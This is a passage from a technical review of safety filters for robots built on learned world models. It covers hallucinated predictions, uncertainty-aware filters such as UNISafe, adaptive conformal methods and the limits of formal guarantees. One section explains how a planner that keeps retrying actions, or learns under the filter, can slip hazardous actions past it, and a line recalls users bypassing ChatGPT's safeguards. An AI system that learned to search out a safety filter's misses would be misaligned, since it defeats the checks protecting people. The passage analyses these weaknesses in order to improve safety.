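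Seo and colleagues demonstrated a more dangerous error with a similar car. It had to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the recordings never showed it entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted the result of driving in, the car vanished from the rectangle and reappeared in a safe place. Researchers call such plausible but false predictions hallucinations. This prediction contains no failure, so a critic trained on it will rate driving into the rectangle as safe.

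The candy-bag robot had a similar problem with unfamiliar bags. Its training recordings showed only a red bag of Skittles on a wooden table. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded lift known to cause a spill, and changed the bag or the background. With green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth over the table, the filter intervened much as before and no sweets fell out. They then tried three kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer, more papery bags. The filter let the robot lift them, and the Classic and Peanut bags spilled. With the Classic bag, the filter began to override the lift before any sweets fell but could not prevent the spill.

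The team suspects that the dynamics model is at fault. The pre-trained DINOv2 encoder probably encoded the bags as the same kind of object, which is enough if they also move in the same way. But the dynamics model was trained on only 1,300 trajectories with one kind of bag, so it had no data on how a stiffer bag moves. A good encoder may even hide the problem by mapping the new bag to a familiar latent state. The team shows individual replays here and gives no failure rates.

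### Why the fallback policy finds optimistic mistakes

Errors that make the future look too dangerous don't cancel out errors that make it look too safe, because the equation for V takes the highest value over all actions. Suppose that each of ten actions has a true value of −0.2, so the robot cannot avoid failure. If the errors in the ten estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest estimate will be about +0.26 on average. The filter would usually treat this state as safe.

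The fallback policy then picks the overrated action, and training carries the inflated value back to earlier states. Double Q-learning reduces this bias when it comes from noise in the critic, but it cannot correct for a wrong world model, because both of its networks learn from the same imagined rollouts. The problem is probably worse for a robot arm, whose actor network can search through movements that appear in none of the recordings.

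In one of Seo and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary latent filter increased a nominal policy's failure rate from 44% to 51%. The nominal policy had learned from 200 safe demonstrations, while the world model had learned from recordings of a different policy. The robot probably got into situations that the world model predicted badly, and the fallback policy then made some of them worse.

### UNISafe

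Seo and colleagues designed a filter called UNISafe to avoid these situations. It adds the world model's uncertain predictions to the failure set, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

To measure uncertainty, the team trains an ensemble of small networks alongside the frozen world model, ten for the car and five for the arm tasks. Each network takes a latent state and an action and predicts a mean and a spread for each number in the next latent state. The networks train on the same recordings but start from different random weights. They learn to make similar predictions where there are plenty of recordings, but their predictions tend to differ where there are too few to constrain them.

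Some uncertainty is harmless for this purpose. If sweets sometimes settle to the left of the bag and sometimes to the right, no amount of data will make the outcome predictable. UNISafe is meant to detect only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data or knowledge. It therefore uses a divergence:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

H is entropy, as in the mutual-information score. Suppose two networks predict whether a lift will cause a spill. If both give a 50% chance, their average is also 50%. Both predict the same random outcome, so the two terms are equal and u is zero. If one network gives a 100% chance and the other gives 0%, the average is again 50%, with an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. But each prediction has zero entropy, so u is 0.69. The team uses a version called the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which can be computed exactly for its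 networks' bell-shaped predictions, without slow sampling.

The networks have to evaluate the latent state and the action together. In the example of the car that jumped out of the rectangle, driving forward from the rectangle's edge was unfamiliar, but the imagined car landed in a familiar place, so a detector that checks only the predicted latent state would miss this. The team tested this with a car that had to stay out of two strips at opposite sides of its arena. The recordings never showed the car entering either strip. With a detector that checked how common the latent state was, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. This fell to 12% when the detector also received the action, and to 5% with UNISafe.

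A threshold u_max separates familiar from unfamiliar steps. For the robot that played Jenga, the team set it with 30 held-out recordings. For each recording, they found the level that u stayed below for 90% of the steps, and they took the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as u_max. By the usual conformal argument, there is at least a 90% chance that a new trajectory of the same kind will exceed u_max in at most 10% of its steps.

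This calibration limits false alarms but not misses. To calibrate the miss rate, the team would have needed examples of hazards that nobody had foreseen. In the test with the strips, raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that the filter passed as safe from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states that the filter recognised as safe from 93% to 85%.

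The new margin function combines the classifier's score with the uncertainty:

l_new(z, u) = min{ l(z), κ (u_max − u) }, where κ is a positive number.

The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u is above u_max. The team solves the same reachability equation with this margin in place of the old one. The resulting unsafe set includes states from which the robot cannot avoid entering unfamiliar states, so the filter can intervene before the robot reaches them. An ordinary out-of-distribution detector would raise an alarm only when the robot arrived, and would not provide a way back. At run time, UNISafe replaces the nominal action if its u is above the threshold or if the next state's safety value is too low.

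### Tests of UNISafe

UNISafe helps most when the recordings show few failures. The team trained filters for a car on 1,000 careful trajectories, which never entered the unsafe set, plus a varying number of random ones. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states), for which guessing would score 0.50.

| Random trajectories added | Ordinary latent filter | UNISafe |
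|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In these tests, UNISafe had help from the car's true position, which a real robot that works from images would not usually have. A car that avoids the obstacle may leave the recorded area, and the filter would then have treated this successful escape as a failure. To prevent this, the team used the true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the area.

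In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. The team ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. One alternative in the table uses COMBO, a reinforcement learning method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty. Another, much like Castañeda and colleagues' filter, learns only from successful runs, so it can recognise failures only through out-of-distribution detection.

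| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Lowered values (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

With this many runs, the drop in failure rate from 30% to 20% is too large to be due to chance. To achieve it, UNISafe overrode the nominal policy about five times as often as the ordinary filter did, and it left more runs unfinished. The cruder measure is based only on the distance between the networks' average predictions, so it can count randomness as missing knowledge. Its failure rate was two points lower than UNISafe's, which could easily be chance, but it left 28% of runs unfinished. COMBO did no better than having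 no filter. The team attributes this to COMBO's lowering of the values, which distorts them so that zero no longer marks the boundary of the unsafe set.

UNISafe also lowered the failure rate of the policy that the ordinary filter had made worse, from 44% without a filter to 15%. But the share of runs that the robot left unfinished rose from 4% to 28%.

The hardware test used Jenga, in which a player pulls a block out of a tower and places it on top. The team recorded 720 trajectories, of which 90 ended in failure, so the data covered only a few of the ways a tower can fall. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the ordinary filter, even though the team had raised the ordinary filter's threshold to make it intervene earlier. UNISafe overrode 19% of the steps, compared with 8% for the ordinary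 filter.

A gap this wide is convincing evidence that UNISafe prevented collapses. But a replay doesn't react to the filter, so this test cannot show whether a robot would still finish its move. The blocks also started in nearly the same arrangement each time, and the team says the filter cannot reliably handle entirely different towers, though it can detect that they are unfamiliar.

### Adjusting to errors at run time

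UNISafe's threshold stays the same while the robot works, however wrong the predictions turn out to be. Two filters from 2026 instead become more cautious when they observe errors. Both use adaptive conformal inference, a form of conformal calibration for data that arrive one step at a time. Ordinary calibration assumes exchangeable examples, but the steps of a trajectory depend on one another, and their errors may grow if the floor becomes slippery. The adaptive version updates its target after every step:

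α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target long-run miss rate, α_t is the rate used to set the current error bound, and λ controls the speed of adjustment. err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the bound, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

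The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of errors. If α_t starts at 0.2, the share of misses after T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. This bound is loose for short tasks. After 100 steps, which take about 7 seconds at 15 decisions a second, it allows misses in up to 37% of steps.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this rule to the safety value. Its filter, ACoFi, compares the critic's value for an action with a new estimate made after the next camera image arrives. If the critic was too optimistic, the filter records the difference. Larger differences raise the minimum value that the nominal policy's next action needs to pass.

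In one test, a simulated car drove to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The results are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, with α = 0.2 for ACoFi.

| Filter | Goals reached | Steps that the value function rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 287 |
| Fixed threshold | 1.2 | 140 |
| ACoFi | 1.2 | 36 |

ACoFi was safer than the fixed threshold by this measure and reached about as many goals, but both filters prevented most of the car's progress. The measure and the method's guarantee both depend on the learned value function. If that function wrongly rates a dangerous state as safe, the state does not count as a violation under either.

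Cao and Bansal address this weakness in *When World Models Lie* by measuring the error of the world model directly. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It encodes the newest observation as the latent state z_t.
2. It measures the distance between z_t and the latent state that the world model had predicted for this moment.
3. It adds this error to a record and uses adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius q.
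4. It predicts the next latent state under the nominal action.
5. It searches for the lowest safety value within distance q of that prediction.
6. It allows the nominal action if this lowest value is above the threshold, and otherwise uses the fallback policy.

When the predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter acts almost like an ordinary one. When they are poor, q is larger, and the filter considers a wider range of possible next states and assumes the worst one will occur. An upper limit on q, calibrated on held-out trajectories, keeps the search away from latent states that match no real scene. The filter starts with q at this limit, so it is most cautious when it has recorded few errors.

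Cao and Bansal proved a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose. With their settings for the real robot, the error could still exceed the radius in up to 45% of steps in the long run, and the bound holds with a probability of only 75%. It also assumes that the new trajectory resembles the calibration trajectories, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. Because of these limits, the case for the method rests on its test results.

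In one of these tests, a car drove 1.5 times as fast in part of its arena as it had in the training data. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed low until the car crashed, and was no higher inside the fast zone than outside it. This is probably because its networks estimate uncertainty from the current state and action, which both resembled the training data. Only the result of the action had changed. The car also crashed with ACoFi, because ACoFi's value function wrongly indicated that the car was getting safer. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the growing gap between predictions and observations, and steered the car away in time.

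In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to those of the other filters. The team then changed the time between steps or fed the world model old images. With these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the robot's situation as unfamiliar. The new filter had the highest success rate and fewer failures than ACoFi or an ordinary latent filter.

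The team tested four filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using 480 runs that replayed recorded throws. All four prevented many of the failures when the throws resembled the training data. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but ACoFi and the ordinary filter prevented almost none. When the images were ten frames (about two thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as the new filter. The search for the lowest value raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is within the 67 milliseconds available.

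### Collecting data where the model fails

An engineer can also try to repair the world model. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on recordings of 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of failure. The encoder may misread a scene from the start, for example by replacing the walls of a new maze with those of a familiar one. The dynamics model may predict the same future whatever action the robot takes. A long rollout may drift into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a goal.

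Each failure would mislead a safety filter differently. If the encoder misrepresents the walls, the filter protects the robot from the wrong obstacles. If the model ignores actions, the fallback policy has no basis for choosing between them.

Hansen and Wang also developed three warning signals that need no labels or extra training:

- **Round trip:** they turn the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again and measure how much the latent state has changed.
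- **Unstable prediction:** the model produces each prediction by gradually removing noise, and they measure how much its answer still moves in the later steps.
- **Different random starts:** they repeat the prediction with different noise and measure how far the answers spread.

They divide each signal by the typical amount of motion in the task, because scenes with a lot of motion otherwise look uncertain. On 9,000 held-out clips, all three signals had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the error in the predicted video. But this error averages over the whole image, and a single sweet falling from a bag changes very few pixels, so a signal that tracks this error well could still miss a spill.

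To repair the model, they tried different ways of collecting 50 new trajectories for each of ten unfamiliar tasks. In one version, the program used the model to predict several trajectories, picked the one with the strongest warning signal and carried it out in the simulator. Retraining on this data raised a planner's score from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from experts or from people playing freely raised the score to 0.362, while random actions lowered it to 0.228. Each figure comes from only three attempts per task. If the result for random actions carries over to real robots, the 1,000 random trajectories in the candy-bag dataset may have been less useful than their number suggests.

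The method would be risky on a real robot because it is designed to lead the robot into situations that the model cannot predict, some of which would be accidents. Hansen and Wang tested it only in simulation and do not know whether their findings hold for larger models or real robot data.

They also compared how well different encoders reproduced images. Their own encoder had a quality score of 38 decibels on its training tasks but only 17 on new tasks, while the best ready-made encoder scored about 36.5 on both. This fits the candy-bag tests, in which a ready-made encoder also worked on new colours.

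### What these defences miss

A prediction can be wrong even when the data are familiar. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can agree on a wrong answer, and the car in the fast zone shows how this can happen. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in recurrent world models, the type UNISafe uses. The researchers started 50-step imagined rollouts from unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks. The rollouts tended to drift back towards familiar latent states, even when the real system would have gone elsewhere. Disagreement within the ensemble then fell while the true error remained high. Berger and colleagues describe their plots of this drift as observations rather than definitive findings.

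Such drift could be dangerous for a safety filter because most recordings show safe behaviour, so an imagined rollout that returns to familiar states will usually return to safe ones. UNISafe has some protection because its safety value depends on the lowest margin along the whole rollout, so later steps cannot cancel out an early step that the ensemble flags as unfamiliar. But if the ensemble flags no steps, the filter treats the false return to safety as real.

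Detection can also come too late. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a network on real transitions to estimate whether a predicted latent state could follow the current one. Its best AUROC in two simulated navigation tasks was 0.80, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen hallucination a higher warning score than a randomly chosen accurate prediction 80% of the time. Errors were easier to locate after they had grown. The most suspicious fifth of the image accounted for about a third of the error in a single prediction, but more than 80% after a long rollout.

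Cao and Bansal's filter compares predictions with real observations, so it can respond only after the model has made a mistake. This was early enough for the car, which entered the fast zone some distance before the obstacle. But if a stiff bag of sweets first moves differently from the prediction during the yank, the spill may already be unavoidable when the filter reacts.

Finally, the fallback policy may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, because it learned only from the same world model. Seo and colleagues suggest that the robot should stop and ask a person for help if the fallback policy's own action has a u above the threshold. In the Jenga task, the robot carried on when the team changed the colour of one block, but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training data.

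Stopping is safe for a robot that is about to pull on a Jenga block, but not for the arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, because the wax keeps getting hotter until someone lifts the pan. For a task like this, the engineer needs an emergency action that does not depend on the world model, such as a fixed upward movement, and has to check in advance that this action is safe from wherever the robot might be.

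## What can be proved about a latent safety filter

Tests such as the Jenga replays show how often a filter failed in the situations engineers tried. A guarantee must also cover situations they did not try, and for a latent safety filter it holds only if all six of these requirements are met. The labels must mark the real harm. The encoder must preserve the difference between safe and dangerous states. The latent dynamics model must predict accurately enough. The value function, barrier or classifier must not rate dangerous states as safe. The fallback policy must work wherever it takes over. Finally, the conditions at run time must match the proof's assumptions.

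Each result so far covers only part of this chain. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for errors in the dynamics model. Mootz and colleagues also account for the information that the encoder discards. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) accounts for noisy measurements. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration to bound prediction errors over a short plan. The maze study, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, bounds how often a calibrated filter lets a hazard through.

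| Link | What has to be true | Who addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | They mark the real harm | Nobody: all five take the definition of harm as given |
| Encoder | Safe and dangerous states get different latent states | Mootz and colleagues |
| Dynamics model | Its errors are small enough | Lutkus and colleagues (worst case), Nath and colleagues (with a chosen probability) |
| Value function, barrier or classifier | It does not rate dangerous states as safe | Lutkus and colleagues (one hand-written barrier), Nath and colleagues and the maze study (rate of misses) |
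| Fallback policy | It works wherever it takes over | Nath and colleagues (a controller that follows a plan); the maze study assumes it |
| Run-time conditions | Sensors and situations match the assumptions | Wu and colleagues (sensor noise within known limits) |

### A margin for prediction errors

Suppose an engineer has a barrier function B over latent states, and a controller that meets the barrier condition in the world model. Lutkus and colleagues worked out what this implies for the real system. They write the condition with a decay rate r, which is the largest fraction of B that the system may lose in one step:

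B(z′) ≥ (1 − r) B(z).

This is the earlier barrier condition with r = 1 − α. Here z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts. The encoder will compute the actual one from the next observation, and it may lie up to a distance e from the prediction. If B has the Lipschitz constant L, its actual value can be lower than predicted by at most L × e:

B(actual next state) ≥ (1 − r) B(z) − L e.

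These losses can lower B only so far, because the condition also pulls negative values back towards zero. At B = −L e / r, the pull equals the loss, so a system that starts at or above this value never falls below it. By the theorem, the real system then stays safe if no unsafe physical state has a latent state with B at or above −L e / r.

For example, let L = 2, e = 0.05 and r = 0.5. An error can lower B by up to 0.1 per step, and the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If B starts at 0.4, its lowest possible values over the next four steps are 0.1, −0.05, −0.125 and −0.1625. They approach −0.2 but never cross it. The engineer therefore has to design B so that every state where B is at least −0.2 is safe.

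A gentler filter needs a larger margin. Some LatentCBF tests used α = 0.85, which corresponds to r = 0.15. With the same L and e, the margin would be about 0.67.

The theorem also requires the barrier condition to hold where B is slightly negative, since errors can push the system there. In that region, the condition forces B to rise. A safety value function guarantees only that some action keeps the value constant, which is not enough if an error lowers it by another 0.1 at every step. Even an exact value function may therefore fail to meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not directly cover LatentCBF.

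The error e must be the largest error anywhere in the region the proof covers. A low average error is not enough, because a single badly predicted state can cause a failure.

Lutkus and colleagues could meet this requirement in a simulation of two vehicles because they set the error themselves. The vehicles had to stay at least 4.5 units apart, while an unmodelled disturbance of strength 1 constantly pushed them together. A hand-written encoder reduced six state variables to three, which gave the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. In this continuous-time example, L was 1 and the decay rate was 2, so the margin was 0.5 and they set the filter to keep a distance of 5. The controlled vehicle reached its goal and kept the required distance.

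They also trained an encoder that reduced the four state variables of a cart with a pole to two, and applied a related stability theorem, which bounds how close the system will get to its resting point. On the scale of their stability function, the theorem gave a bound of 3.13, while a direct calculation along simulated trajectories gave 1.93, so the bound was loose but still informative. The team checked the theorem's conditions only on sample points and says this is not a rigorous verification. They leave control from camera images to future work.

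### A margin for what the encoder discards

The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues does not allow a safe and an unsafe state to share a latent state inside the protected region. Mootz and colleagues allow states with different levels of safety to share one, and measure how much their safety differs. They call the set of physical states with the same latent state z the fiber of z. Let h(x) be the true safety of a physical state x, with negative values for unsafe states. The engineer picks a reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect D(z) is the largest drop in h from the reference state to any other reachable state on the fiber.

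If B(z) is never higher than the true safety of the reference state, then

h(x) ≥ B(z) − D(z).

In one of the team's examples, the barrier is 0.5, but the encoder ignores a variable that can reach 0.8 and lowers the true safety by 0.5 per unit. The defect is therefore 0.4, and the true safety may be only 0.1. When the team made the ignored variable less stable, it grew larger and the true safety fell below zero, but the barrier stayed at 0.5.

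A filter has to allow for both the dynamics margin and the largest defect. If these are 0.2 and 0.4, the true safety can fall to −0.6 while the barrier works as designed. Subtracting 0.6 from the barrier would restore the guarantee, but it would also make the barrier condition stricter, so the engineer would have to check again that an action that meets it exists everywhere.

Sometimes no margin is large enough. Mootz and colleagues describe a cart that has to balance a pole without leaving a track that extends 2 metres to each side. Their encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so a latent dynamics model can predict the latent state perfectly. They simulated two runs with the same pole angle but different cart positions and speeds. Both runs had identical latent states and actions throughout,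 yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds.

No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish these runs, so the filter needs a different encoder. Comparing predictions with new observations, as Cao and Bansal's filter does, doesn't help because the prediction error is zero in both runs.

A hidden variable does less damage if it settles down by itself, because the fiber defect then stays finite. The defect also stays finite if the variable's effect on safety levels off, even if the variable keeps growing. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that a finite margin exists if safety does not depend on any hidden direction in which errors grow, and that otherwise no barrier over the latent state can certify safety. An engineer who knows the system's equations can check this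 before training a barrier. The encoder in Toso and colleagues' example dropped the unstable variable u, so it would fail the check if safety depended on u.

The team also trained 60 small encoders that reduced the cart's four state variables to two. Half of them had an extra training term that made the cart's position easy to read from the latent state. This term lowered the median estimate of the fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03. With the estimated margins, 29 of these 30 encoders left a region that the theorem could certify if the estimates were exact. None of the 29 usable encoders without the term did. This improvement did not show up as lower prediction error, which was somewhat larger on average for the encoders trained with the term (1.29 compared with 0.96).

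These figures show which encoders could support a proof. In practice, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the figures are not evidence that one group was safer. The count also depends on the decay rate. With a rate of 1 instead of 4, only 3 of the 30 better encoders left a region to certify.

### Why recordings cannot supply the margins

Comparing a world model's predictions with the encodings of recorded images gives a sample of its errors. But the first margin depends on the largest error over all physical states in the region, including states that nobody recorded. Finding that maximum, or proving an upper limit on it, requires a description of those states and of how the real system moves between them.

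The second margin is even harder to estimate from recordings. The engineer has to compare the true safety of physical states that share a latent state, but recordings almost never contain two such states, and their labels show only whether a state failed, not how close it came to failing. The overlap from the maze study needs only labelled recordings, but it is used to compare encoders and does not provide a margin for a proof.

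Mootz and colleagues could estimate their margins because their encoders took the cart's true state as input. An engineer who could measure the true state of the bag and its sweets would have much less need for a latent filter. The analysis also covers only encoders that compute the latent state from the current state alone, so it does not yet extend to recurrent world models like the one in the car benchmark.

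### Checking a set of states at once

Even when a system has a known state, its sensors measure that state imprecisely. Wu and colleagues therefore check a barrier for every state compatible with a measurement. They represent these states as a zonotope, a box-like shape that may be slanted and have many pairs of parallel faces. They then calculate a second zonotope that is guaranteed to contain the encodings of all these states, and take the lowest barrier value in it. For a linear barrier, this minimum is the value at the centre minus the largest possible decrease from it within the zonotope.

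Suppose the barrier is 0.05 at the centre and the uncertainty can lower it by up to 0.07. A filter that checks only the centre would classify the state as safe, even though the barrier could be as low as −0.02.

The team simulated a drone that carried a load on a rod through a gate about 1.2 metres wide. The encoder reduced the drone's 16 state variables to 8, and three linear barriers tracked vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the energy of the swinging load. The drone passed safely from all five starting conditions with the set-based check, from one with a check of the centre only, and from two with the same fixed safety margin for all three barriers. In 135 of 3,324 barrier checks, the centre looked safe but part of the set did not.

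The fixed margin failed because the uncertainty lowered the vertical barrier by 0.070 on average, but the energy barrier by only 0.006. The margin of 0.031 was too small for the vertical barrier and about five times too large for the energy barrier.

These results do not prove that the simulated drone is safe. The largest prediction error near the gate was 2.46, measured as a distance between latent states. Allowing for this error left no margin in any of the three barrier conditions, so the guarantee for the latent model did not extend to the simulated drone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the safe flights as empirical evidence. The controller also used the drone's known dynamics to calculate how each action would change the barriers.

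A set-based check does not remove the fiber defect either. It covers the latent states that a noisy measurement might correspond to, but it cannot distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one if both share the same latent state.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) suggests verifying camera-based controllers without latent variables. Earlier work replaced the camera with an image generator that takes a latent vector as input. Since the numbers in that vector have no physical meaning, engineers must set wide limits on them, and the proof must cover far more images than necessary. The paper instead uses a model that produces one image for each physical state. This makes verification easier but again requires a known physical state.

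### Pixels to Proofs

Nath and colleagues start from images and do not need the true state to plan. Their method, SLS², is a planner rather than a filter for a separate policy. It plans a short sequence of actions in a world model and surrounds the predicted latent states with a tube, a region at each step that should contain the actual latent state even if the predictions are somewhat wrong. A feedback controller keeps the tube narrow by correcting deviations from the plan. The planner looks for plans whose whole tube stays within the range of familiar latent states and avoids states a classifier marks as violations.

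Conformal calibration of the prediction errors on recorded transitions sets the width of the tube. If a plan of T steps may fail with probability at most δ, each step is allowed a failure probability of δ/T. For example, a 10% limit over ten steps allows 1% per step. The probability that any step fails is at most the sum of the ten probabilities, or 10%, even if the errors depend on one another.

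The team tested the planner in three simulated tasks, each with 35 combinations of start and goal. A two-joint arm had to avoid folding into a forbidden range of angles, a second arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres, and a pair of arms had to move a rope over a bump. The latent states include the change since the previous image.

| | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
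|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the latent state | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Steps in the tube | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe runs, SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Safe runs that also reached the goal, SLS² | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| Safe runs, same planner without the tube | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Safe runs, latent reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |

The tube clearly helped with the cube and the rope. The reachability filter in the last row was the team's own version of Nakamura and colleagues' method, so a better-trained one might perform better. Even with no violations in 35 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as about 10%.

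The theorem is much narrower than these results. It shows only that the actual latent state will probably stay inside the tube for the length of one plan, 5 or 10 steps. It does not guarantee that the planner will find another safe plan afterwards. For the rope, the team set the error level at 40%. Even if this level applies to the whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance that the state stays inside the tube for ten steps, or half a second at the recording rate.

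The proof also assumes that the errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and that the feedback controller works as designed. It approximates the learned dynamics near the plan as linear. The classifier has its own conformal threshold and its own miss rate, which the tube theorem does not include. A rule in the simulator supplied the classifier's labels, so they were correct by definition.

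The planner needed 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, while each step in the cube and rope data lasted 0.05 seconds. The team also used its world model to stretch a real rope with two robot arms, but with a simpler planner and no safety constraint.

### What a 2% miss rate means after 60 steps

The maze study proves a guarantee for a single step. Suppose the ball is in a state from which braking would prevent a collision, and that braking always keeps it in such states. If the filter misses at most 2% of hazards, one filtered step takes the ball out of these states with probability at most 2%.

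A run in the maze has up to 60 such steps, and 60 × 2% is 120%, which says nothing. A more useful estimate also takes into account how often the filter faces a hazard. In the recorded data, about 17% of actions were hazards. The chance that a step contains a hazard and that the filter misses it is then

0.02 × 0.17 = 0.0034, or about 0.3%.

Over 60 steps, the chance of at least one miss is at most about 20%, and would be about 18% if the misses were independent. If they came in clusters, fewer runs would contain a miss, but those runs would contain more of them, and the average number of misses would stay the same.

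Lowering the limit for 60 steps to 1% would require the filter to miss no more than about 0.1% of hazards. Calibrating it would take about 1,000 recorded hazards, and the filter would refuse many more safe actions. Even at a less strict setting of 0.2%, the filter with a separate safety encoder refused 28% of safe actions, up from 16% at 2%.

A better nominal policy also helps. If only 1% of its actions were hazards, the limit for 60 steps would be 1.2% with the same filter. But the limit grows with the number of steps. At 15 decisions a second, 60 steps take four seconds, and after ten minutes the robot would have made 9,000 decisions. The sum of the probabilities would then be 180%, which is too high to be a useful limit.

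Calibrating one component does not limit how often the whole robot fails either. UNISafe's calibration, for instance, limits how often it flags familiar trajectories as uncertain, but does not limit how often a tower falls.

### When the planner reacts to the filter

The 20% figure depends on the assumption that every step resembles the calibration data, which came from random actions. A planner chooses actions to reach a goal, so the hazards it encounters may be easier or harder to detect than those in the calibration data. When the filter used the planner's own latent state, only about 4% of the planner's runs ended in a collision, but this result does not follow from the theorem. The team leaves extending the theorem to a planner's actions for future work.

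The problem gets worse if the planner tries another action whenever the filter rejects one. Suppose the planner has ten candidate actions, all hazardous, and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With 100 candidates, it is about 87%. The filter still misses only 2% of the hazards it checks, but the robot carries out the ones it misses.

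This can happen if a planner simply keeps searching for an action that the filter allows, even if defeating the filter is not its objective. A planner trained with the filter in place can learn the same behavior, because only actions that pass earn reward.

Interventions also change which states the robot visits. The calibration recordings may contain few examples of a bag that the fallback policy has stopped halfway through a lift, but a filtered robot could spend much of its time in such states. Recording new data with the filter on helps only until the filter changes again, because a change such as a new threshold leads to different interventions and therefore different states.

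*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this problem for robots that move among other agents. Each update of the robot's policy changes how the other agents behave, so the previous calibration no longer applies. The method adds a margin to the safety distance, large enough to cover the change that the next update could cause. Using it for a latent filter would require a bound on how far a new policy can shift the latent states and their errors.

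The surroundings can change without any action by the robot. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives denser traffic, poor visibility and different social norms on the road as examples, and widens the conformal limits to allow for such shifts.

Hidden causes can also mislead a filter when the physics stays the same. Suppose people lifted full bags slowly and empty bags quickly during recording, and nobody noted which bags were full. Fast lifts would look safe in the data, but the robot would spill the first full bag it lifted quickly. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) develops a certificate for such cases, using "latent" to mean unobserved. The certificate limits the long-term probability of failure instead of the risk at each step. The paper demonstrates it in numerical simulations.

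### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Well before most of these results, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining world models with proofs for AI systems of every kind. The proposed system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the AI against the specification and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

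The paper argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI. For example, OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

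A latent safety filter's learned world model, failure classifier and safety value function roughly correspond to the three parts. But Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect that matters for safety. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate, allowing for at least everything that could really happen. Ordinary world models are not trained to do this. The one in Seo and colleagues' test predicted that a car driving into an obstacle would reappear in a safe place, and a flawless verifier would have accepted that prediction.

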